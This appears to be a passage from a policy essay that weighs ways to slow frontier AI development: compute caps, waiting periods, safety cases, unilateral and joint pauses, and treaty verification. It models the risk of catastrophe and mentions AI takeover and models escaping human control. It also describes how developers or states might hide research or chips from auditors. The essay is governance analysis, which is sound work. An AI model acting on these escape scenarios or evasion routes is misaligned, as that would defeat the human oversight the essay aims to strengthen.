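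The required productivity depends a good deal on the other inputs. If the risk at full speed were 25 percent instead of 75, with the other inputs unchanged, the final hazard would be 12 times the ceiling. Safety research would then need ten and a half months, and 0.35 of the assumed productivity might be enough. If instead the ceiling were exactly 1 percent per company, as in the AI Futures Project's example, the final hazard would be 94 times the ceiling, and the minimum productivity would rise to about 0.64 of the assumed level.

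The results also depend on whether lessons from today's models apply to much more capable ones. If half of the early safety knowledge became useless by the end, Gan's policy of learning first would require safety research to be more productive than originally assumed.

A monthly ceiling is also an odd way to limit total risk. A hazard that stayed at Gan's ceiling for all 30 months would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than at full speed. The simulated risk is much lower because the hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of that time. The ceiling also forbids some policies that would greatly reduce the total risk. For example, the 12-month pause at the start lowers the total risk from 75 to 15 percent, but the hazard would still exceed the ceiling in the last few weeks of development.

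A government could avoid both problems by limiting the total hazard over the whole period. It would still need monthly estimates to know how much of the allowance was left.

### Fixing the danger or fixing the dates

Economists have long compared rules that fix a price with rules that fix a quantity, because fixing one leaves the other uncertain. Gan applies this comparison to AI. A risk ceiling fixes the level of danger but allows delays if safety research goes badly, while a limit on computing power fixes the schedule and lets the danger vary.

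The table shows how large the difference can be. Gan set each rule to cause a 12-month delay if safety research is as productive as assumed. The last column covers ten versions of the model, each with different assumptions about safety research and with the rules adjusted to match.

| Rule | Delay at assumed productivity | Delay at a quarter of it | Effect on the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
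| Risk ceiling | 12 months | 52 months | From 24 points higher to 74 points lower |
| Minimum shares of compute | 12 months | 12 months | 15 to 71 points lower |
| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | 12 months | 12 months | 21 to 68 points lower |
| Lag on research models | 12 months | 12 months | From 12 points higher to 36 points lower |

The ceiling can raise total risk because it slows development only once the existing models are already dangerous. A lag has a similar weakness because it delays development most when AI is improving fastest. Minimum shares and an early pause move compute into safety research while waiting is still fairly safe.

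If safety research achieves nothing, the minimum shares raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points and the lag raises it by about 17, because both add time without adding protection. A pause at the start would still help slightly, because developers would have more compute afterwards and get through the dangerous stages faster.

Few governments would keep to a cap on monthly risk that turned a one-year delay into four years, especially while foreign rivals kept developing the technology. A limit on computing power is easier to keep, but the danger could grow even if officials followed it exactly. It therefore needs regular revision, like an adaptive speed limit.

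### Capping the compute used for research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of compute that a company uses to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay by a year the "intelligence explosion", the rapid acceleration that may follow once AI automates AI research.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. In the example of a company without a cap, about 66 percent of compute goes to making AI more capable. Cutting this share to 15 percent divides it by 4.4. If total compute doubles every six months, it takes about 13 months to grow by a factor of 4.4, so the capped company does this research with as much compute as it would have used without the cap about 13 months earlier.

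But the delay never gets much longer than that, because the cap is a share of a growing total. Companies could shorten it by buying more chips. A cap on the absolute amount of research compute would be much stricter, because that amount could not grow with the industry. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to negotiate a more durable agreement.

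The cap also has to be enforceable. Under the proposal, each company would log every job that runs on its chips, then use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into research that improves capabilities and everything else. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Any work that makes AI even slightly more capable would count towards the cap, including safety research with that side effect.

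This strict definition closes a loophole, but it may discourage useful safety work. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably could make it safer and more capable. Under the August proposal, a company could have counted such work as safety research if it published the results.

In a longer version of the proposal under the same title, Dean and Larsen (2026) acknowledge that a company determined to cheat could get around the basic procedure by running research on somebody else's chips or misclassifying it. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent with extra measures. If that means 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15 percent for research might really be using 21 percent. Under Gan's assumption that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, its research would be about 18 percent faster than the cap allowed.

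Other rules would need these records too. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company that has agreed not to use its newest model for research could still use it on unmonitored chips. Only a rule as drastic as switching off the chips would avoid this problem.

### Should customers or researchers give up the compute?

A cap on research limits the compute used to make AI more capable. A regulator could instead limit the compute used to serve customers, which would leave the pace of development unchanged. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two by how much risk each removes for a given loss of services.

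In the main case, customers give up services worth about two months of normal use during the 18-month period, and the compute goes to safety research, most of it early. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. If the original risk is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. This delays no capabilities. Allowing the regulator to take compute from development as well would lower the risk by less than one more percentage point.

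If Gan's assumptions are right, a regulator could remove almost a third of the risk without slowing AI development. Customers should be the ones to give up compute in this case because they benefit greatly when development ends and the chips used for research become available to serve them. Slowing the research would delay that benefit. This conclusion holds if customers would eventually get more than about 64 percent of the compute. If they would get less, finishing early is worth less to them, and development should give up some compute too.

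The conclusion also depends on the share of compute that development uses now. Gan assumes 50 percent. Above about 64 percent, taking some away causes relatively little delay, and development becomes the better place to cut. Based on one frontier company's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending appears to go to something other than serving paying customers. Gan takes this as a reason to cut development first, which supports Larsen and Dean's cap. However, some of that 73 percent may pay for safety research or idle chips. If those uses came to more than 9 percentage points, development's share would be below 64 percent.

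### Waiting before AI improves AI

Amodei prefers a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a company develops a significantly more capable model, during which the company could not use that model to help build later ones. A government agency could extend the period substantially. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version as an experiment.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much time this would gain. The table includes the estimate for the compute cap.

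| Measure | Median estimate of the delay |
|---|---|
| Postponing one large training run by six weeks while other research continues | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | 2 weeks for fully automated AI research, 4 weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60 to 90 day waiting period | 2 months for fully automated AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
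| 15% cap on research compute | About a year for the intelligence explosion |

A waiting period can delay progress by more than its own length because each new model starts helping with research late, so its successor arrives late and then has to wait as well. Postponing one training run has little effect because researchers keep improving their methods. The estimated delay is two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

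All these estimates come from members of the AI Futures Project, so they aren't independent evidence. The waiting-period figures are the middle of a wide range. They are based on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. If the rule didn't cover small improvements, a company might release many small updates and argue that none of them is significantly more capable.

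Two months is not much time for safety research. If productivity is as Gan assumes and safety gets the usual 5 percent of compute, two extra months at the start of the period would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 69 percent. Lifland therefore calls the 60 to 90 day period a good first step but wants a longer one. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland expects that making it very small would take many years, longer than the United States could safely wait without an agreement with China.

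A compute cap slows research immediately, whereas a waiting period has little effect while humans still do most of the research and a large effect once AI does. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (LessWrong, 2026), elifland and romeo judge the cap to be about as good as a waiting period or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. If one were much easier to pass into law, they would support that one. That seems sensible, since the difference in merit between the two policies is smaller than the uncertainty about either.

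### The dispute over safety cases

The main alternative to limiting every company's speed is to stop only those that can't show their models are safe. Under this approach, a developer has to convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. If it fails, development stops until the company has dealt with the auditors' concerns.

The AI Futures Project's August proposal for a risk ceiling relied on such assessments, though the project warned that they would need more preparation. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), which the project published on 30 November, argues against using them to set the pace now. Westover compares the policy to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be slower than expected.

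Westover argues that a company can be dangerous without deploying a dangerous model. For instance, thieves could steal its algorithms and use them to build one. A rule that blocks only deployment would also make companies more reluctant to release their models or test them on tasks where they might misbehave, and the public would know less about what AI can do.

These are good objections to a narrow rule, but a broader one could answer most of them. Amodei wants companies to assess both security and alignment when they begin training a model or using it internally. He also wants the government to be able to block training and internal use, not just commercial release. A company with poor security could then fail the assessment before it had a finished model for anyone to steal.

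Westover's more serious objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Under the rule, auditors who found no case convincing would in principle have to stop every company. But Westover expects them to approve dangerous models, because the assessments would be complicated and rest on personal judgement, and the pressure to continue would be enormous. Companies would then carry on as before, with official approval.

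That prediction seems plausible, because the companies' current risk reports are vague and their evaluators have little power. But Westover also worries that safety cases could stop development for too long and let an adversary build powerful AI first. A rule that depends on unpredictable judgements could lead to either outcome, but the two dangers need different remedies. Stronger auditors would make it harder to approve a dangerous model, but they could also stop a safe one more easily.

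The best argument for safety cases is that they reward companies for becoming safer, whereas a compute cap treats careful and reckless developers alike. According to elifland and romeo, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger likewise prefers to block the internal use of models, as part of a system based on risk assessments, rather than move compute away from research. Safety cases also let AI advance quickly while the danger is low, which would give researchers more time to work with capable systems.

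Westover thinks risk assessment should inform the pace of development, along with other considerations. The disagreement is mostly about what to do until the methods are good enough. Westover would first restrict research directly, perhaps by allowing only models at least six months old, or by limiting research to between zero and 10 percent of the compute spending at the end of 2026. Meanwhile, companies would improve their security and researchers would develop better ways to assess risk. Other companies and countries would also have more reason to believe a company that slowed down now than one that promised to stop later, since such a promise is easy to make.

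Lifland, who shares Westover's doubts, still thinks the government should be able to block a dangerous model, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits. So a government could adopt a compute cap now and keep the power to stop a particular model, without waiting for a reliable way to measure risk. It would still have to judge the risk, however. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent would see little reason for even a 15 percent cap, while someone who puts it at 75 percent might want a cap of zero, and the government can't determine who is right by auditing the companies' chips.

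## When rivals keep going

A cap on AI research in one country does not reduce the danger from developers elsewhere. Suppose two developers each have an independent 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The world's risk is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36 percent. If one of them stops for good and the other carries on as before, the risk falls to 20 percent.

But stopping can make the world less safe if rivals keep going. Suppose the danger ends once somebody builds a superintelligence that works as intended. A careful leader would run a 10 percent risk of catastrophe in building it, and a careless follower 40 percent. If only the leader stops, the follower builds it instead, and the world's risk rises to 40 percent. In June 2026, Anthropic warned that slowing down alone could backfire in this way, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026).

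The objection that rivals would keep going applies to pausing alone, but people often raise it against pausing together. In Astral Codex Ten's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an opponent answers every proposal for a joint pause with China by warning that China would race ahead.

### Stopping alone

In *Against SURA*, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) argues against a position he calls SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". It holds that companies and countries that take the danger seriously must stop building advanced AI whatever their rivals do, and that employees should quit. Alexander objects that SURA includes no plan for what happens if the race continues.

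Alexander would prefer a global pause that lasts for decades. As a backup, he wants the companies that care most about alignment to stay ahead and then pause together near the end of the race, for as long as their joint lead allows. During that pause, they would use AI on the brink of superintelligence to do alignment research, then release their system just before less careful companies caught up. A careful company that stopped today would have no lead left to use for that later pause. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander restating this order of preference in December.

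How much the backup plan helps depends on how long a lead the company has over its rivals. If a company in Gan's model moved all its compute to safety research, its hazards would halve about every three months. A six-month lead would therefore remove about three-quarters of the later danger, and a one-month lead about a fifth. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks Anthropic will probably end up with a lead of less than a month.

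Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that Alexander has attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped training frontier models, and perhaps also its smaller experiments on capabilities. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a common definition, and moves its staff to alignment and products instead of laying them off. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, the company starts training again.

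An example with invented numbers shows how much the last condition matters. Suppose the world's risk is 30 percent if the leader keeps going and 10 percent if everyone pauses. If the leader stops for good and nobody follows, a less careful company takes over and the risk is 40 percent. Stopping then lowers the risk only if the chance that others follow is above one in three. If the leader would instead resume after a short trial when nobody follows, its smaller lead would raise the risk to 32 percent, and the chance that others follow would only have to be above one in 11.

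A conditional pause can be hard to carry out because rivals might slow down only a little, or promise to stop later, and the company would have to decide whether that was enough. Irving accepts that companies rarely act on such ambiguous evidence, and therefore denies that a conditional pause is always easier to ask of them than an unconditional one.

A more basic objection to Alexander's backup plan is that every competitor can use the same reasoning. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) argues that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted like that. If American and Chinese developers each consider themselves the responsible ones and speed up to stay ahead, both end up racing. A conditional pause does better on this test, since everyone would stop if everyone followed the rule "I will stay stopped if you stop too".

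Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that a global pause probably won't happen and that much of humanity's chance depends on a backup plan. But he expects that reasonable calls to stop would also help that plan, and notes that the practical differences between the two sides are smaller than they look. Most people in this argument would welcome a joint pause and differ mainly over how much of a lead to risk in trying to get one.

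Lifland proposes a national version of the conditional pause. The United States would stop AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a deal. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

### When competitors agree to stop

Alexander's backup plan requires competing companies to pause together, which may be illegal. American competition law bans agreements that restrain trade, and an agreement among competitors to produce less is a standard example. Good motives are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price, even though the society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public.

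Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let companies hold safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), the subscribers claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

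Executives' public support for a slowdown is weak evidence that their companies agreed to one, because several executives can want the same thing without coordinating. American courts also generally protect competitors who jointly ask the government for a law, as the signatories of the July open letter did. But even a failed lawsuit can discourage cooperation because it is expensive to defend against, and plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

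A company that stops on its own makes no agreement with anyone. Irving's conditional version carries somewhat more antitrust risk, since regulators have sometimes treated a public offer to cut output if competitors do the same as an invitation to collude. A government limit on all the companies would be safest for them. That would solve the problem among American companies, but Chinese developers could continue.

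### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They assume that a company about six months behind needs that long to catch up. Gan argues that it usually takes longer, because the follower makes much of its progress by copying the leader, and copying slows as there is less left to copy.

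Let G be the gap when the leader halts, a the amount the follower gains each month from its own research, and δ the share of the remaining gap that it closes each month by copying. The follower then catches up after

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months. Suppose its own research closes 3.4 percent of the original gap each month and copying closes 13 percent of whatever remains. At the start it closes over 16 percent a month, a pace that would finish the job in six months. But copying fades as the gap narrows, and catching up takes 12.

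The 12 months and the six-month lag are both assumptions taken from the AI Futures Project. Gan calculated from these figures that copying must account for about 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured that share, and if it is much lower, a halted leader has less time.

The table shows the world's risk in Gan's simulations when the follower keeps racing. It gives two results for each policy, depending on whether the first country to finish can stop the other from causing a catastrophe.

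| What the leader does | World's risk if the first to finish ends the danger | World's risk if the follower also finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves research compute to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Gives 5% of compute to research and 25% to safety | 41% | 86% |
| Uses only older models for research | 87% | 97% |
| Keeps to a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |

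If the first country to finish ends the danger, a 12-month pause by the leader alone is nearly as good as a joint 12-month pause, which leaves a 27 percent risk. This favours a limited pause like Irving's. The main advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer. If the leader paused alone for more than 12 months, the follower would overtake it. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7 percent, and one of 36 months lowers it to 2.3 percent.

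If the follower also completes its own development, a pause by the leader alone barely helps. Even the 24-month joint pause then leaves a 79 percent risk, because the follower finishes with less safety knowledge. So the case for pausing alone depends heavily on what the winner could do to a rival's AI. Gan suggests some "defensive intervention" but doesn't model one.

A leader could also protect its technology better. If security halved the rate of copying, rivals would take about 15 months to catch up instead of 12. The leader could use the extra time to pause for longer, which would lower the world's risk from 29 to 18 percent.

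### How a domestic ceiling can backfire

In Gan's simulations, the risk ceiling lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent if foreign rivals are ignored. But with a rival racing, it raises the world's risk from 80 to 97 percent. The ceiling holds the leader back for a long time just short of the finish, while the follower almost catches up and runs equally capable AI with fewer precautions. The follower's contribution to the world's risk rises from 13 to 47 percentage points.

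This result depends on several assumptions. The follower never slows down in response, and its safety research adds knowledge at half the leader's rate. Three-quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the advance, where the ceiling causes most of the delay. The danger also ends when somebody finishes, so each month of delay adds a month of exposure. If the danger did not end then, the world's risk would be 99 percent with or without the ceiling.

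The result is a good reason not to judge a domestic rule by domestic risk alone. Domestic rules can still help, though. In the same simulations, limiting research to 5 percent of compute and giving 25 percent to safety halves the world's risk. That rule spreads the delay over the whole period and allows much more safety research.

### Why an agreement has a clock

If both countries pause, each could gain by secretly starting again. Gan treats this as a game in which each country gets 2.5 units if both pause and 1 unit if both race. If only one advances, it gets 3.2 units and the other gets 0.6. These payoffs are invented, but they follow from stated beliefs that the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both race.

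Suppose inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability p, and the other country then restarts, so that both end up racing. Cheating does not pay if

2.5 ≥ 3.2 × (1 − p) + 1 × p, or p ≥ 32 percent.

Inspectors have to detect cheating before the cheating country catches up, and that gets harder as the pause goes on. Both countries keep installing chips, so a program that begins later has more compute and closes the same gap faster. The follower needs 12 months to catch up if it begins at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it begins two years later.

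More frequent discoveries require more inspections, which cost money. In the example, enough inspections to make an average of one discovery a year cost each country 2.25 units. An agreement is worth 1.5 units more than a race, so neither country will pay for more than 0.67 discoveries a year.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Expected findings a year needed to deter it | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
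|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.38 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.45 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.53 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.65 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1 unit, so the agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when catch-up time falls to 6.9 months. An outsider would see no change, because the leader is still as far ahead as on the first day.

The date moves a great deal when the inputs change:

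| Change to the example | Last month in which an agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 19 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 25 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 32 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 11 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 11 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It can't start |

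Shared safety research helps because it makes a pause safer and so more valuable to both sides, while a country that cheats loses the benefit. The table also suggests a remedy missing from Gan's example, which is an agreement to limit new chips as well as new models. Time runs out only because compute keeps growing, so such an agreement would allow more time.

There are two reasons to treat these dates as illustrations. First, a 32 percent chance of being caught deters a government that calculates as the model assumes, but a government that cheats anyway succeeds 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent would require six times as much monitoring at the start, over three times the most that either country would pay for. Second, the model treats being overtaken as a decisive loss even if it is temporary. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the frozen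 leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still finishes first. If only finishing first matters, the follower has little reason to cheat.

### Two designs for an agreement

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario of the group's plan for an international slowdown, called Plan A. In their announcement, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) present it as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scher and colleagues at the research institute MIRI propose a stricter treaty, which they expect might have to last for decades.

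| | Plan A | MIRI's treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What governments count | Chips and total compute | Chips, and the operations used in each training run |
| What they inspect | Data centres, training runs and AI research, all of which is public | Data centres, training methods and the work of AI researchers |
| How they punish cheating | "Mutually assured compute destruction" | Sanctions and visa bans, then action to disrupt the project |
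| When restraint ends | A planned restart in 2040, or later if alignment remains unsolved | When alignment research has succeeded for years and experts agree that its methods work |

MIRI's treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The ban would be strict immediately, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the upper limit. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty would exempt specialised systems such as those in self-driving cars.

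An executive council, initially the United States and China, would run the treaty. Both would press other countries to join, because a deal between the two alone would last only until the next country caught up, probably within a couple of years. Besides a record of success in alignment, the conditions for lifting the limits might include controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build the next systems. Scher and colleagues leave the details open to debate.

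The designs treat research in opposite ways. MIRI would prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. The compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. If that continued for five years, a training run at the treaty's limit could produce a model that would take 240 times as much compute to train today. Plan A would allow research but make all of it public, so that every country could see what the others were doing and dozens of companies could catch up with the leaders.

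Public research would make cheating easier to notice, but it would also make the rivals more alike, which on Gan's account shortens the time an agreement can hold. If the two countries had equal AI and equal compute, and a 12-month lead were enough to be decisive, an agreement could hold only until about month 12. Plan A's full pause lasts 60 months, so it would need far cheaper monitoring than Gan's example assumes, or a punishment worse than a return to racing. Destroying a cheating country's data centres would be such a punishment, but governments might doubt that anyone would do this to a nuclear power.

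### Hidden chips and secret projects

In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), one expert says an AI slowdown could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. The main difficulty is that neither side would trust the other. China would assume the United States was hiding chips, and the United States would assume the same of China.

MIRI's proposed treaty would put inspectors in data centres and ban anyone from keeping more than 16 top-end chips (Nvidia's H100 or the equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored sites. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips through sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers. A hidden cluster of 16 chips, running at about half its top speed, would need roughly four years to reach the treaty's upper limit on training compute. It would pass the lower limit in about two weeks, so the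 treaty could reliably stop the large training runs that matter most, but not small, unapproved ones.

History gives some reason to worry about secret projects. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built a huge weapons program. But that treaty had no inspections, and germs are much easier to hide than thousands of chips and their power supply. An AI project becomes easier to hide if algorithms improve so much that a dangerous system needs few chips, which is the reason MIRI gives for restricting research.

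Inspections also create risks. Scher and colleagues accept that inspectors might learn valuable secrets. Gan's monitoring cost covers only money and staff, so a government that feared spying would agree to less monitoring than the model suggests.

Another weakness is that the treaty would leave existing chips intact. A country that openly broke the agreement could use them at once, leaving the others little time to react. If countries dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding would take a violator perhaps a decade, but people would also lose today's AI. MIRI would keep the chips and rely on strong enforcement, but admits this may not be the best balance.

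### Who would hold the power?

A body that tracks every large computer and questions researchers could become a tool of oppression. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because if a company built an aligned superintelligence, one to ten people might control it. The AI Futures Project fears the same outcome, and Plan A includes public research and many competing companies partly to prevent it.

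This is a fair comparison with an unrestrained race, but people could also choose domestic limits, which concentrate less power than a worldwide system. Whether domestic limits would be enough depends largely on how long safety research takes, and Lifland thinks it would take longer than America's lead over China would last.

One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that a government that believes superintelligence is near and dangerous enough to justify a deal with China may take over the AI companies. Plan A assumes the government would leave them in private hands.

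### When governments disagree about the risk

Scher and colleagues argue that governments don't need to agree on an exact probability, because even a 10 percent chance of extinction should make them act. They add that some governments might support a halt for other reasons, such as unemployment or the stability of nuclear deterrence. But probability estimates still affect how long a deal can last.

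Suppose the follower in Gan's example thinks every risk is a quarter lower than the leader does. It then has less to gain from a pause and more to gain from cheating, so it will pay for less monitoring even though more is needed. By the model's formulas, the agreement could last about three months instead of 19. If the leader paid part of the follower's monitoring costs, the agreement could last about six months. If the follower thinks every risk is half as large as the leader does, no agreement can start, even if the leader helps pay for monitoring.

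Very high estimates can also prevent a deal. If a race is almost certain to end in disaster, a government that catches its rival cheating may prefer to keep waiting, and the rival knows this. When Gan uses the 80 percent risk from the simulations, the leader's threat to restart is not believable for the first six months, until safety research has made a race survivable enough. The agreement can then hold from about month 6 to month 10. If racing at full speed carries a 25 percent risk instead, the agreement barely lasts beyond the first day.

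Governments therefore have reasons to misstate their estimates. A worried government might play down its fears so that its threat to restart remains believable, and a sceptical one might exaggerate its doubts to get a better deal. Negotiators would do better to share the evidence, for example by letting both countries' scientists run the same tests on the same models. If the results moved both sides' estimates in the same direction, they would also change what each side was willing to concede.

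A shared estimate would be most useful at the end of a pause. Suppose two governments agree to restart once the risk falls below 5 percent, and later one puts it at 3 percent and the other at 10. If either may restart alone, the more optimistic government decides for both. If both must consent, the more worried one can block the restart, and the other may start to cheat. The two governments could reduce this problem by agreeing before the pause on which tests would count, who would run them and what results would permit a restart, while neither knows which side the results will favour.
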